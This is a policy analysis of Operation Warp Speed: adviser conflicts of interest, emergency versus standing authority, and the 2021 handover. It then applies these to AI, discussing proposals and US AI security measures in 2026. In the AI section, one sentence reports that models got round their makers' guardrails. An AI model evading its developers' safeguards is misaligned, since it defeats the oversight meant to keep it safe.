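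Moncef Slaoui refused to sell his GSK shares, which he called his retirement, and said he would not take the job if he had to sell them. HHS therefore hired him through Advanced Decision Vectors, a consulting firm that had a contract with NIH. His own contract took effect on 18 May and set his pay at $1,000, which HHS said he would not claim. HHS released the contract in October, after months of requests, according to WSHU's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* (2020).

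The firm's advisers signed an addendum about their investments. The copy for Carlo de Notaristefani, the manufacturing adviser, is HHS's *Financial Holdings and Non-Disclosure Statement* (2020), and it contains these terms:

- Advisers had 48 hours to leave the boards of companies working on COVID-19 products under the programme.
- They could keep their shares but could not buy more in the drug industry.
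- They had to give NIH any gain above that of a drug industry fund, measured on their last day of work.
- They could leave the gift in a will, to be paid after both they and their spouse had died.
- Stock options and unvested shares were exempt.

James Clyburn, who chaired the House subcommittee investigating the programme, found the same gift clause in Slaoui's form and called the requirement "toothless" (Clyburn, 2020). Slaoui was 61 and his wife 50, so NIH might have waited decades for the gift.

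HHS had told Congress that Slaoui would donate "any increase" in value, but the formula covered only gains above the fund's. If his $10 million of shares had risen to $12 million while the fund rose 15 percent, he would have owed NIH $500,000 and kept $1.5 million of the gain, along with his cash dividends. This was partly reasonable, because he could have earned the 15 percent on any basket of drug shares. But the formula counted gains only up to his last day of work, and a vaccine company would make most of its money after that.

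The drafting was also careless. Read literally, the formula subtracts 15 percent of the starting value rather than 115 percent, so Slaoui would have owed $10.5 million, which no one can have intended. Jacob Frenkel, a former lawyer at the securities regulator, told KFF Health News that the agreement was "poorly drafted" and should have stopped advisers from exercising options while they worked for the government.

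Slaoui held nearly 500,000 GSK shares when he retired, or about one in ten thousand of the company's roughly 5 billion. Even if GSK had kept the whole $2.1 billion as profit, his part would have been about $210,000, roughly 2 percent of what his shares were worth. His Moderna options gained about $2 million in four days on one trial announcement. The Moderna holding, which he sold, was therefore much more sensitive to the programme's decisions than the GSK shares. An employee with the GSK shares would still have had to get a waiver, sell them or stay out of the decision.

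Slaoui had sat on the board of Lonza, which makes Moderna's vaccine under contract, and his form also listed shares in the company. HHS later wrote to Clyburn that Slaoui had left the board before receiving any equity, while ProPublica reported that he had kept his shares. He may have listed shares he was due to receive as a director, but neither account explains the listing.

### Adviser or decision-maker?

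Senators Menendez, Warren and others asked the White House to make Slaoui sell his drug industry holdings and leave his company boards. On 28 May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and another campaign group asked the HHS inspector general to decide whether Slaoui was really a special government employee.

The inspector general's office replied in July that Slaoui would probably serve more than 130 days and so did not qualify as a temporary employee. It added later that month that it had no power to change anyone's employment status. Holman and Jorge, in *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*, then asked whether someone who serves too long to be a temporary employee is a regular one. By law, a federal employee is someone who holds a civil service appointment, performs a federal function and works under a federal official's supervision. Slaoui arguably met the last two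 conditions, but HHS had never appointed him to the civil service.

HHS said on 30 July that Slaoui was a contractor who advised federal leaders and would make no decisions on grants, contracts or licences. A spokesperson later added that the programme's board, which included both secretaries, approved its investments every week.

In an October interview Slaoui said he was not a decision-maker but had "significant influence". He also described scientists and officials reaching a common view, and said "we make that decision". Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), joined by Representative Katie Porter, quoted the interview to him as evidence that he was doing an official's job.

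HHS was probably right that Slaoui signed nothing. That helps show he could lawfully work as a contractor but does little to answer the worry about bias. Section 208 covers advice, as Warren and colleagues pointed out in August, so it would have applied to an employee doing exactly the work HHS described.

Other inquiries made little progress. The consulting firm gave Clyburn's subcommittee 18 pages and refused to hand over more without a subpoena. At the end of October, Warren and Porter asked the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which oversees much federal buying, to examine the contract. Slaoui resigned in January 2021 and agreed to stay for about four weeks as a consultant, according to SowetanLIVE's *Biden's transition official says Operation Warp Speed chief adviser has resigned* (2021). Nobody has publicly shown that he broke a rule that applied to him, but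 the main complaint was that so few rules applied to him.

### The other consultants

Advanced Decision Vectors also supplied de Notaristefani and two advisers on treatments, William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, who had both worked for Pfizer. Erhardt had left that May, and he and Harrigan still owned an interest in the company when it won its vaccine order in July. Erhardt also held shares in Thermo Fisher, which sold testing materials to the government, and in PhaseBio and Incyte, which were testing possible COVID-19 treatments. De Notaristefani had owned 665,799 shares in his former employer Teva, which made hydroxychloroquine.

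HHS left all these holdings outside the donation rule. Clyburn objected that the forms certified the companies as having no part in COVID-19 products, which was plainly wrong for Pfizer. But de Notaristefani's form also covered companies "otherwise not related to my performance of work". HHS could have used those words to defend Teva, since de Notaristefani worked on making vaccines, and perhaps Pfizer, since the two former Pfizer employees worked on treatments. The wording is a much weaker defense for PhaseBio and Incyte, because Erhardt was advising on the kind of product those companies were testing.

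De Notaristefani also shows why the programme wanted people from industry. A career official without factory experience might have missed the risks he saw at Emergent's plant in June 2020.

### Did the awards favour GSK?

The Sanofi and GSK award gives grounds for suspicion. It was the programme's largest to that date, at up to $2.1 billion for 100 million doses, and the FDA never authorized the vaccine. The price came to as much as $21 a dose, compared with $16 for Novavax and $19.50 for Pfizer.

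The other evidence points mildly against favouritism. The Sanofi-GSK award also covered clinical trials, which Pfizer paid for itself, and GAO valued the Sanofi production agreement at only $1.8 billion. Sanofi and GSK were large manufacturers using a proven method, so they fitted the programme's selection criteria. That July the programme also backed Novavax, a direct competitor using the same method. The Sanofi-GSK vaccine's failure is weak evidence of favouritism, since AstraZeneca's vaccine also never reached Americans and Slaoui had no known stake in that company.

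None of this rules out subtler bias. An adviser might be slower to give up on a struggling project at an old employer, or might ask harder questions of its competitors. A financial stake could also have influenced which eight of the 14 candidates officials dropped. To check, a researcher would need to compare Slaoui's recommendation on each candidate with ratings from independent experts, who would see the data available in mid-2020 without company names. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Six awards are also too few for a statistical test. The awards look reasonable, but the records that could show bias are missing.

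### The case for hiring him anyway

The argument for appointments like Slaoui's has four premises:

1. Very few people have run vaccine development on a large scale.
2. Nearly all of them hold stakes in drug companies.
3. If the government made them sell everything, it would lose them or wait too long for them.
4. Their contribution is worth more than the risk of bias.

Slaoui had led the development of several vaccines at GSK, and few people had comparable experience. But the administration reportedly also considered Elias Zerhouni, who had run research at Sanofi, and Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech.

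HHS told Clyburn that it was "virtually impossible" to find qualified people with no financial interest in such companies. It gave no count, but the names above make the claim plausible, and a government looking for people who had run an AI laboratory would probably have the same trouble. Still, people can sell shares. Scott Gottlieb and Mark McClellan, both former FDA commissioners, accepted the federal limits on investments while in office. Gottlieb later joined the board of Pfizer, and McClellan joined that of Johnson & Johnson.

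The weakest premise is that requiring Slaoui to sell his shares would have delayed his appointment or lost him altogether. He said he would refuse the job if he had to sell his GSK shares. But he sold his Moderna holding within days, so selling need not take long. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told NPR that hiring Slaoui as a contractor was probably quicker than the usual ethics review. That is a reason to hire him on a contract at first, but a weaker reason to keep him on one for eight months.

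Hiring Slaoui on a contract also let HHS avoid a legal difficulty it seldom mentioned. HHS argued that it needed him, but the waiver based on need covers only special government employees on advisory committees. To make him a regular employee while he kept his shares, an official would have had to find that a $10 million interest was too small to matter. The official could have argued that one award would barely move GSK's share price, but would then have had to defend that finding in public.

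The gain from hiring Slaoui exceeded the risk if the alternative was to do without him. At $130 billion a month, one day's delay cost the country over $4 billion, about 400 times the value of his GSK shares. But the government could also have hired him without the shares, or on stricter terms, and benefited just as much from his expertise. It also had to consider public trust, since surveys in 2020 found that as few as half of Americans were committed to taking a vaccine. Warren and her colleagues argued that his finances would discourage more people from getting vaccinated, though they offered no evidence that anyone had refused a vaccine because of them.

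### Remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with tax relief | Any future gain from the company | Loyalty to former colleagues | Some candidates refuse |
| Blind trust | Knowledge of current holdings, once the trustee has sold the old ones | The original stake until then | Fees and time to set up |
| Recusal | Involvement in matters that affect the holding | The holding itself | Loses the expert where the expert knows most |
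| Public disclosure | Hidden interests | The conflict itself | Paperwork and loss of privacy |
| Keeping advisers from signing | Awards made by the adviser alone | Influence over what others sign | Little |

The government already helps officials sell shares to resolve a conflict of interest. A certificate of divestiture lets them postpone capital gains tax on the sale if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds. One purpose of this relief, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), is to attract and keep highly qualified people. If all of Slaoui's $10 million had been taxable gain, he could have postponed a federal tax bill of about $2 million, at the top rate of 20 percent. HHS would have had to hire him as a regular employee, because the relief excludes contractors and special government employees. He might still have refused to sell, since he wanted GSK's steady dividends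 and a broad fund would probably have paid less.

A blind trust would have done little to resolve Slaoui's conflict of interest. The trustee does not tell the owner what the trust holds, but Slaoui would have known that he had put GSK shares into it. The shares would have remained a conflict until the trustee sold them, and he objected to selling.

Recusal works better for specialists than for leaders. Erhardt could have stayed out of matters involving PhaseBio and Incyte and still had plenty to do. Slaoui would have had to avoid GSK's vaccine and arguably its competitors too, since a decision to back one company affected the prospects of the others. That would have removed him from most of the job. Federal rules do not generally require a written record of a recusal, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether an official has recused.

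Disclosure would have been the easiest remedy. The advisers' forms dated from May, and HHS could have published them then, but a House subcommittee did so in September. Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal proposed a law requiring pandemic advisers to file public financial reports (*Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information*, 2020), but Congress did not pass it.

The protection HHS relied on most was that Slaoui could not sign contracts, which would have stopped him from simply awarding one to GSK. But the two secretaries who chaired the board were a former drug company executive and a former soldier, and they would naturally have deferred to him on questions such as which vaccine had the better early data.

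If Slaoui had still refused to sell, HHS could have tightened the agreement without delay. It could have made him pay NIH when he left, counted gains for a year or two afterwards, and included options. He would have kept his dividends and his original $10 million. If an adviser had turned down those terms, the government would have learned before hiring him that he wanted to keep the profit.

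## Temporary commands and permanent authority

HHS wrote Slaoui's ethics terms within days of his appointment because the programme he was to advise was new. A government can do such work in advance if it gives a permanent body standing authority, meaning powers, staff and a budget in place before an emergency begins. Alternatively, it can build a command when the crisis comes and close it afterwards, the approach HHS and DOD took in 2020.

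### The case for each

D'Souza and colleagues point out that agency heads, regulators and company managers will accept exceptions to their authority and usual rules if they expect the exceptions to end. They would probably resist permanent exceptions. Irvin Stewart, deputy director of the office that coordinated American research in the Second World War, wrote in 1948 that once the pressure of war lifted "not all the king's horses" could hold his colleagues together.

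A temporary command also has one goal, and its end date limits the harm from loosened rules. Congress accepted shorter notice of large contracts in 2020 because people were dying. It would have had much less reason to give that freedom to an office meant to last for decades.

The first argument for a permanent body is that its staff could practise on less urgent purchases before an emergency. DOD's purchasing officials told GAO that they used some contracting methods for the first time during the pandemic, including one that lets DOD negotiate much as a private buyer would and aims for a deal within 60 days. The officials were learning these while buying the vaccines, and said the methods took a lot of expertise and staff time. A permanent body would also still exist when Congress wanted to know what had gone wrong. GAO did not finish following up its recommendations on the programme's closure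 until 2025, more than three years after the partnership had dissolved.

Permanent bodies can decay, however. A preliminary draft by D'Souza and colleagues gives the example of the Public Health Emergency Rapid Response Fund, which Congress authorized in 1983 so that money would be ready as soon as officials declared an emergency. Congress has put nothing into it since fiscal year 1999, and its balance had been zero for about eight years when COVID-19 arrived. The Strategic National Stockpile did have money, but some communities received expired masks or broken ventilators from it in 2020. About 20 million of its doses of a vaccine that works against mpox had also expired before the 2022 outbreak.

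HHS had a permanent preparedness office throughout, and its record was poor. In January 2022, GAO added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal activities. HHS had taken some steps on 115 of GAO's recommendations since 2007 but had failed to address 72 others, according to *HHS is at ‘high-risk’ of failing to respond*, from the television station KTVZ.

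The most important factor seems to be whether a permanent body has real work between emergencies. BARDA paid for drug development every year, DOD's buyers bought equipment, and the CDC's ordering system handled routine childhood vaccines. All three were useful within weeks. The emergency fund and much of the stockpile failed after sitting idle.

### How improvised was the command of 2020?

Operation Warp Speed was less of an improvisation than its dates suggest.

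| Part of the work | What already existed | What officials added in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing vaccines | BARDA, created in 2006, and NIH's research | Six teams that mixed HHS and DOD staff |
| Buying | DOD's purchasing office, Army contracting staff and a consortium agreement of 2016 | Direct access to senior leaders |
| Getting scarce supplies | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Ratings for the vaccine companies |
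| Shipping | The CDC's 2016 contract with McKesson | Kits of needles and syringes, and rehearsals with the states |
| Tracking doses | Separate state registers | Tiberius, which combined their data |
| Leadership | Two departments with separate chains of authority | The joint command |

Officials could therefore sign the memorandum of understanding in June and large production contracts in July and August. A country that copied the memorandum without something like BARDA or DOD's buyers would have little more than an organisation chart. Supporters of permanent authority can fairly cite much of the programme's speed as evidence for their view.

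The right-hand column supports the other side. The powers of HHS's top preparedness official dated from 2006, but no one had joined BARDA's scientists to DOD's buyers until the pandemic forced them to. According to Hall and Packard, nothing like Tiberius existed in May 2020. So the leadership and the links between agencies were new, though most of the powers and skills were old. The departments' later attempt to hand the work to one of them showed how well those links would last.

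### The handover of 2021

In July 2021 HHS and DOD set up a team, with a chair from each department, to move everything to HHS by 31 December. They divided the work into nine lines and had started on all of them by 15 October. DOD officials trained their HHS counterparts for about a month, then assisted while the HHS officials took over, a method the military calls "left-seat, right-seat".

HHS later told GAO that its own staff already did two of the nine lines, and it assessed its staffing for the other seven.

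| Line of work | What HHS found |
|---|---|
| Legal advice | Already HHS's own |
| Research and clinical trials | Already HHS's own |
| Developing and manufacturing vaccines and treatments | Enough skilled staff |
| Budget | Enough skilled staff |
| External affairs | Enough, after filling one post |
| Security | Short of staff, and needed several more contractors |
| Supply, production and distribution | Short of logistics and communication skills |
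| Distributing treatments | Staffing needs with no plan to meet them |
| Data and information technology | Staffing needs with no plan to meet them |

The four lines with unfilled needs included most of the work DOD had done well. For supply, HHS signed a contract on 15 October to bring in outside staff, but on 1 December it was still waiting for them and had taken over none of that line's responsibilities. DOD staff were to continue the supply work past the end of the year. Hall and Packard report that on 7 December the deputy secretaries of the two departments nevertheless decided that the partnership had completed all the key transition tasks. The partnership dissolved on schedule, while the Omicron variant was causing a steep rise in cases.

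HHS had already arranged to keep using the Department of Defense's contracting expertise, the most important skill it had borrowed, until at least September 2023 under the purchasing agreement that DOD announced in May 2021. DOD executed about $90 billion of contracts for HHS between 2020 and 2023, according to HHS officials whom D'Souza and colleagues cite. HHS has asked Congress for similar contracting powers.

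HHS rejected two recommendations in GAO's draft report: that it finish its transition milestones before DOD left, and that it complete its staffing assessments and plan how to fill the gaps. HHS replied that it had completed the transfer and the assessments by 1 January 2022. GAO dropped the recommendation on milestones because the transfer had already happened, but kept the one on staffing. HHS's assessments had found shortages, and it had no strategy for ending them. HHS set out a hiring plan in a June 2023 memo, nearly 18 months after the handover. By November 2024 it had moved the first group of temporary staff into permanent jobs, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

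Hall and Packard, who helped to run the handover, are more positive about it. They say the risk was "more psychological than anything else" and that leaders were right to keep to the plan when the Delta variant made people want to delay. They also say that no established process existed for moving a critical mission between departments, and that such a transfer needs a longer lead time than one inside a department. The shortages may not have delayed any vaccine, since DOD was still supplying buyers and logisticians, but GAO published its report less than three weeks after the handover, too early to tell.

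The ending therefore supports part of each argument. Unlike many emergency bodies, the partnership closed as planned, after two extensions. But the skills belonged to people who worked for DOD, and HHS could not acquire them by taking over the partnership's formal structure.

### What is left of it

HHS gave the work to the new HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element (H-CORE), part of the department's preparedness office, which also contains BARDA. With H-CORE, the preparedness office became solely responsible for developing, manufacturing and distributing the country's COVID-19 vaccines, according to HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2024). Later in 2022 HHS elevated the preparedness office to a separate agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), partly because it had taken on H-CORE, the American Hospital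 Association reported in *HHS elevates, renames preparedness office*.

ASPR's *H-CORE* web page still describes the office as "permanent", but the office no longer has its own budget line, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Budget line, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CORE | 15 | none | none |
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield, which buys medicines and vaccines for the stockpile | 825 | 850 | 725 |
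| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |

H-CORE's $15 million budget was small even while it lasted. Officials had estimated that Tiberius alone, which passed to the CDC, would cost about $32 million a year to run. ASPR could be paying for some of H-CORE's work from other accounts, so the missing budget line does not prove that every function has stopped. But an office with no money of its own is poorly placed to lead the next vaccine campaign.

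About $105 million of the proposed 2027 cut to BARDA would move to a new line for staff costs, leaving an actual cut of roughly $290 million, or 28 percent. ASPR's total budget would fall from about $3.69 billion, the sum of the lines in its *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026), to $3.34 billion. Within that smaller total, ASPR asks for more money to make medicines and their ingredients in the United States. The government is running on stopgap funding, so the 2027 figures remain requests.

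In July 2026 federal health agencies estimated that BARDA needs $33.2 billion over the three years from 2027, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays at its present level, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre. The $5.3 billion covers more than BARDA's own budget line. Agencies tend to ask for a lot when asked what they need, and the covering letter to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) states that the figures do not replace the President's request. Even so, the estimate for 2027 alone is $13.7 billion, about ten times what the President requested for BARDA and Project BioShield together.

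ASPR's standing is also uncertain. In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. proposed putting it under the CDC, less than three years after HHS had made it independent. Former officials told NOTUS that the move could stop ASPR from preparing the government for emergencies (*A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*). HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* still presented the department's reorganisation as a proposal in April 2026, and an acting head signed ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

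### Project NextGen and the messenger RNA projects

The programme's other successor was Project NextGen, which the Biden administration launched in April 2023 with a budget of $5 billion. BARDA and an NIH institute ran it jointly to develop better treatments, COVID-19 vaccines that last longer and block more transmission, and new ways of giving vaccines, such as skin patches. It had awarded about $2 billion when D'Souza and colleagues wrote their draft. They noted that it mostly used ordinary research awards, without the advance purchases that had guaranteed companies a buyer in 2020, and they worried that its broad aims would make it drift. It has no line in ASPR's budgets for 2025 to 2027, so it never became a regular part of the agency's work.

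The Trump administration then turned away from messenger RNA, the technology behind the first two COVID-19 vaccines Americans received. In May 2025 HHS announced $500 million for a vaccine platform that uses whole killed viruses, an older method, and cancelled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. On 5 August it said that BARDA would wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few contracts in their final stages continue. Kennedy justified the cuts by saying that these vaccines do not protect effectively against infections of the upper airways, such as COVID-19 and flu.

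Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against it faded within months. But most of the benefit in 2021 came from preventing severe illness and death. The decision also goes against the reasoning behind the 2020 portfolio, in which a second or third vaccine of the same type added less than a weaker candidate of a different type. Moderna and Pfizer still have their mRNA technology, factories and commercial products, but the country has lost much of the federal work on using that technology against the next virus, when its speed would matter most.

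Permanent authority lasts only as long as Congress and the President fund it and want the work done. H-CORE lost its budget line within four years of opening. BARDA, which is much older, survived but dropped a whole line of research when its political leaders changed.

### Arrangements in between

Robertson argues in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (2023) that governments can use the programme's methods one at a time for problems that do not justify the whole programme. This suggests keeping the parts that take years to build and adding the leadership in a crisis.

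D'Souza and her co-author Christopher Snyder propose a standing task force that holds regular exercises. Staff from ASPR, DOD, the FDA and other agencies would join it for two to four years, under one leader from the civil service and one from industry. It would have its own budget and gain extra powers during a public health emergency. Each year a White House office would suggest about five problems, and the task force would choose one with a clear end product and work on it as if it were urgent. Its members would also rotate the stockpile, sending goods to hospitals and clinics before they expired.

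This answers the main weakness of standing bodies, since the staff would always have work. But one of their suggested exercises is a vaccine against hepatitis C, which infects about 2.2 million Americans. Researchers have no good animal model for the disease and no agreed measure of immunity to it, so the task force would spend its time on unsolved science, which crash programmes rarely settle, according to the published version of their paper. Making a large batch of an existing vaccine to a deadline would be better practice for buying, inspecting and shipping. Urgency is harder to rehearse. In 2020 leaders could reach a cabinet secretary by phone because the secretary was worried about the same thing, and an annual exercise will not often get that attention.

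Contracts that the government negotiates in advance would cost less. Officials and companies would settle the terms on inspections, data, ownership and termination before an emergency, then fill in the product, quantity and price when one came. The CDC's shipping contract with McKesson and DOD's consortium agreement both worked this way. This may save little time, because urgent awards took only about two months in 2020. A better reason to negotiate early is that officials could insist on terms they had no time for in 2020, such as stopping payments to a plant that fails inspection. A company with the only working vaccine could still refuse to sign, as Pfizer refused several of DOD's clauses.

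Idle factory capacity is expensive and easily neglected. HHS paid Emergent about $27 million a month, or $324 million a year, for reserved space. Suppose a severe pandemic comes once in fifty years and a ready plant would bring vaccination forward by a week, which is worth about $30 billion on the estimates for 2021. The expected benefit is then $600 million a year, so the fee is worth paying only if the plant has a better than even chance of working when the government needs it. Emergent's plant wasted about three-quarters of its output. A factory that makes other products every week, under a contract that lets the government take over some lines, has trained workers and recent inspections, so it should be much more likely to work.

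Congress could also pass a law that lets the President activate a joint command for a fixed period, with its leadership, contracting powers and reporting duties set in advance. This would have shortened the 105 days between the first emergency declaration and the announcement of Operation Warp Speed only if the President had wanted to use it. A President might also use the command for something else. Campaigners urged President Biden to declare a climate emergency so that he could restrict oil drilling and exports. He did not, but another President might use a ready-made command to bypass Congress. It would help to define the emergency narrowly and require a vote in Congress for the command to continue. The law would also need money behind it, or it would end up like the fund of 1983.

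The length of the time limit matters. A 180-day limit starting on 15 May 2020 would have run out on 11 November, eight days after a presidential election and a month before the FDA authorized the first vaccine. Congress would have had to vote on the programme at a delicate moment. A one-year limit would have lasted until May 2021, when the country was about to have enough vaccine for every adult.

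The same law could trigger an audit automatically. GAO began its review of the programme only in July 2020. Weeks earlier, HHS had hired Emergent, whose plant FDA inspectors had faulted in April.

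## Proposals for an AI version and what the US government has now

The choice between temporary and permanent authority arises for AI too, but an "Operation Warp Speed for AI" can mean at least three different projects:

- helping companies to build more powerful AI sooner;
- speeding up defences, such as the repair of weak software, and research on making AI systems safe;
- running the government's response to an AI emergency.

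### Building AI faster

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argued for a programme to build AI faster. Its goal would be "AIR-10", an AI that automates machine-learning research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one.

Laye drew on a forecasting exercise by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that involved six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They doubted that the government could run a new Manhattan Project, because most leading researchers work for a few private companies. They also thought those companies were poorly protected against foreign spies. Laye therefore preferred a partnership modeled on Operation Warp Speed. The government would set the goal and the tests for meeting it, pay for a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and guard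 the laboratories against espionage. Laye was certain that this could produce AIR-10 in a year.

The main weakness of the comparison with vaccines is that AI companies have plenty of reason to hurry without a subsidy. Public money sped up vaccine factories because a company that built early bore the cost while almost all the benefit went to others. An AI company keeps much more of the gain from being first. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude Mythos without a program like Warp Speed. When it announced the model in the spring of 2026, the company and the administration at first tried to restrict access because the model was so good at finding flaws in software, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

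A programme like Operation Warp Speed would also have to choose which companies to back. The administration rejects that role, and officials wrote in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that they were not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

Laye's case for government help with security is better. If spies steal a model and use it for attacks, the company that built it suffers only part of the harm, so it will probably spend too little on preventing theft.

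### Building defences faster

The same reasoning favours public spending on defences. If an AI could exploit a flaw in a widely used program, repairing the flaw would protect every hospital, bank and water company that runs the program, but none of them would gain enough to justify paying for the whole repair.

Mythos made the problem urgent. Experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar tools or were about to, so restricting one model could not protect the country for long. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm the flaws they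 find, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

The Treasury had done little on AI before that spring. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work on AI.

The clearinghouse is the government's closest equivalent to a Warp Speed for defence, but it has no new money and companies do not have to take part. The White House budget office was to look for existing grants that could pay people to develop AI tools for finding flaws. In 2020, by contrast, officials could offer a company a billion dollars to start work immediately.

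Patches also require a handoff like the one in December 2020, because somebody at each hospital or bank has to install them. Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But Horizon notes that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. If the clearinghouse finds flaws much faster than small organisations can repair them, attackers could have a long list of known weaknesses to exploit.

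Safety research is harder to speed up in this way. A tester can check whether a patch fixes a flaw, but it is much harder to show that an AI system will follow its instructions in situations nobody has tried. Klare reports that the administration changed its approach partly because models got round their makers' guardrails. More money could still help, but a deadline like the one for vaccines would probably weaken the tests without producing answers sooner.

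### Getting experts in time

An emergency response would depend on people who understand the AI systems involved, and most of them work outside government. In 2024, Akash Wasil and co-authors examined how well federal agencies could detect and respond to AI threats. In late 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of hiring. It describes seven crises that could occur within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and a military system failure that causes unintended escalation.

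The study found some capable federal teams, but they were often small and overworked, and few had the mix of skills needed for a crisis that spans several fields. Agencies can already borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or appoint temporary experts and consultants, but ordinary hiring procedures, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow these routes down. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter.

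In 2020 DOD avoided this problem by reassigning its own staff, while HHS got round it by hiring Moncef Slaoui through a consulting firm.

The study recommends six changes:

- a list of the AI security experts each agency already has;
- a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts with clearances, ready for officials to call up;
- "zero-hour" contracts, which officials agree in advance and activate only when they need the work;
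- wider powers to hire from private companies;
- faster and more consistent security clearances;
- better recruiters and training for federal hiring teams.

A reserve would also give officials time to deal with conflicts of interest before an emergency, by finding out what shares an expert owns and agreeing on a sale or a recusal. Some conflicts would remain, because the people who best understand a dangerous model are likely to work for the company that made it.

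Trump ordered a reserve of this kind in a memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Officials could therefore meet the 3 October deadline just by starting work on it. The public text does not cover clearances, pay or members' shareholdings, which are the details most likely to cause delay.

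The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover everything from preparation to recovery, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. It may appear in a classified annex that officials were to issue within 90 days. That June, a member of the House filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that called for classified and unclassified exercises on crises involving advanced AI.

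### What officials can order, buy or ask for

The June directives gave officials some real power over the government's own systems and suppliers, but little over AI companies as such.

| Arrangement | What officials can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's binding directives | Order civilian federal agencies to protect their systems | Order companies, states or hospitals to do the same |
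| Treasury's clearinghouse | Coordinate the search for flaws and the release of patches | Make anyone take part, or spend new money |
| Voluntary testing framework | Test models that developers choose to share | Demand a model or stop its release |
| Contract rules in the June memorandum | Buy AI systems and end contracts with suppliers | Direct companies that do not sell to national security agencies |
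| Commerce Department's testing centre | Test models and advise | Demand a model or stop its release |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and report to the President | Sign contracts or compel companies, on what the White House has announced |

Under the testing framework, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of DOD that handles signals intelligence and code security, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not permit compulsory licensing.

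The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. Because the timetable is tied to a planned release, the framework also gives officials no view of a dangerous model that a company is using privately and does not want to share.

The administration said on 3 August that it had completed the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since they could guide an attacker, but that reason does not apply to the start date or to what a company must do.

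The government has more influence as a customer. In May 2026 DOD announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to switch off or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

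This followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted in February that DOD not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and by September the dispute was in federal court. Ending a contract is a poor way to respond to an emergency because the government may lose the help of the people who know the system best.

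In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which fall outside both directives, to limit foreign access to one frontier model, Horizon reports. This was the strongest recent use of compulsion. That power might help keep a model out of foreign hands, but it gives officials no control over how the company runs the model in the United States.

### The testing centre at Commerce

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order of 29 September in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

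The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and the director before that lasted only days. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

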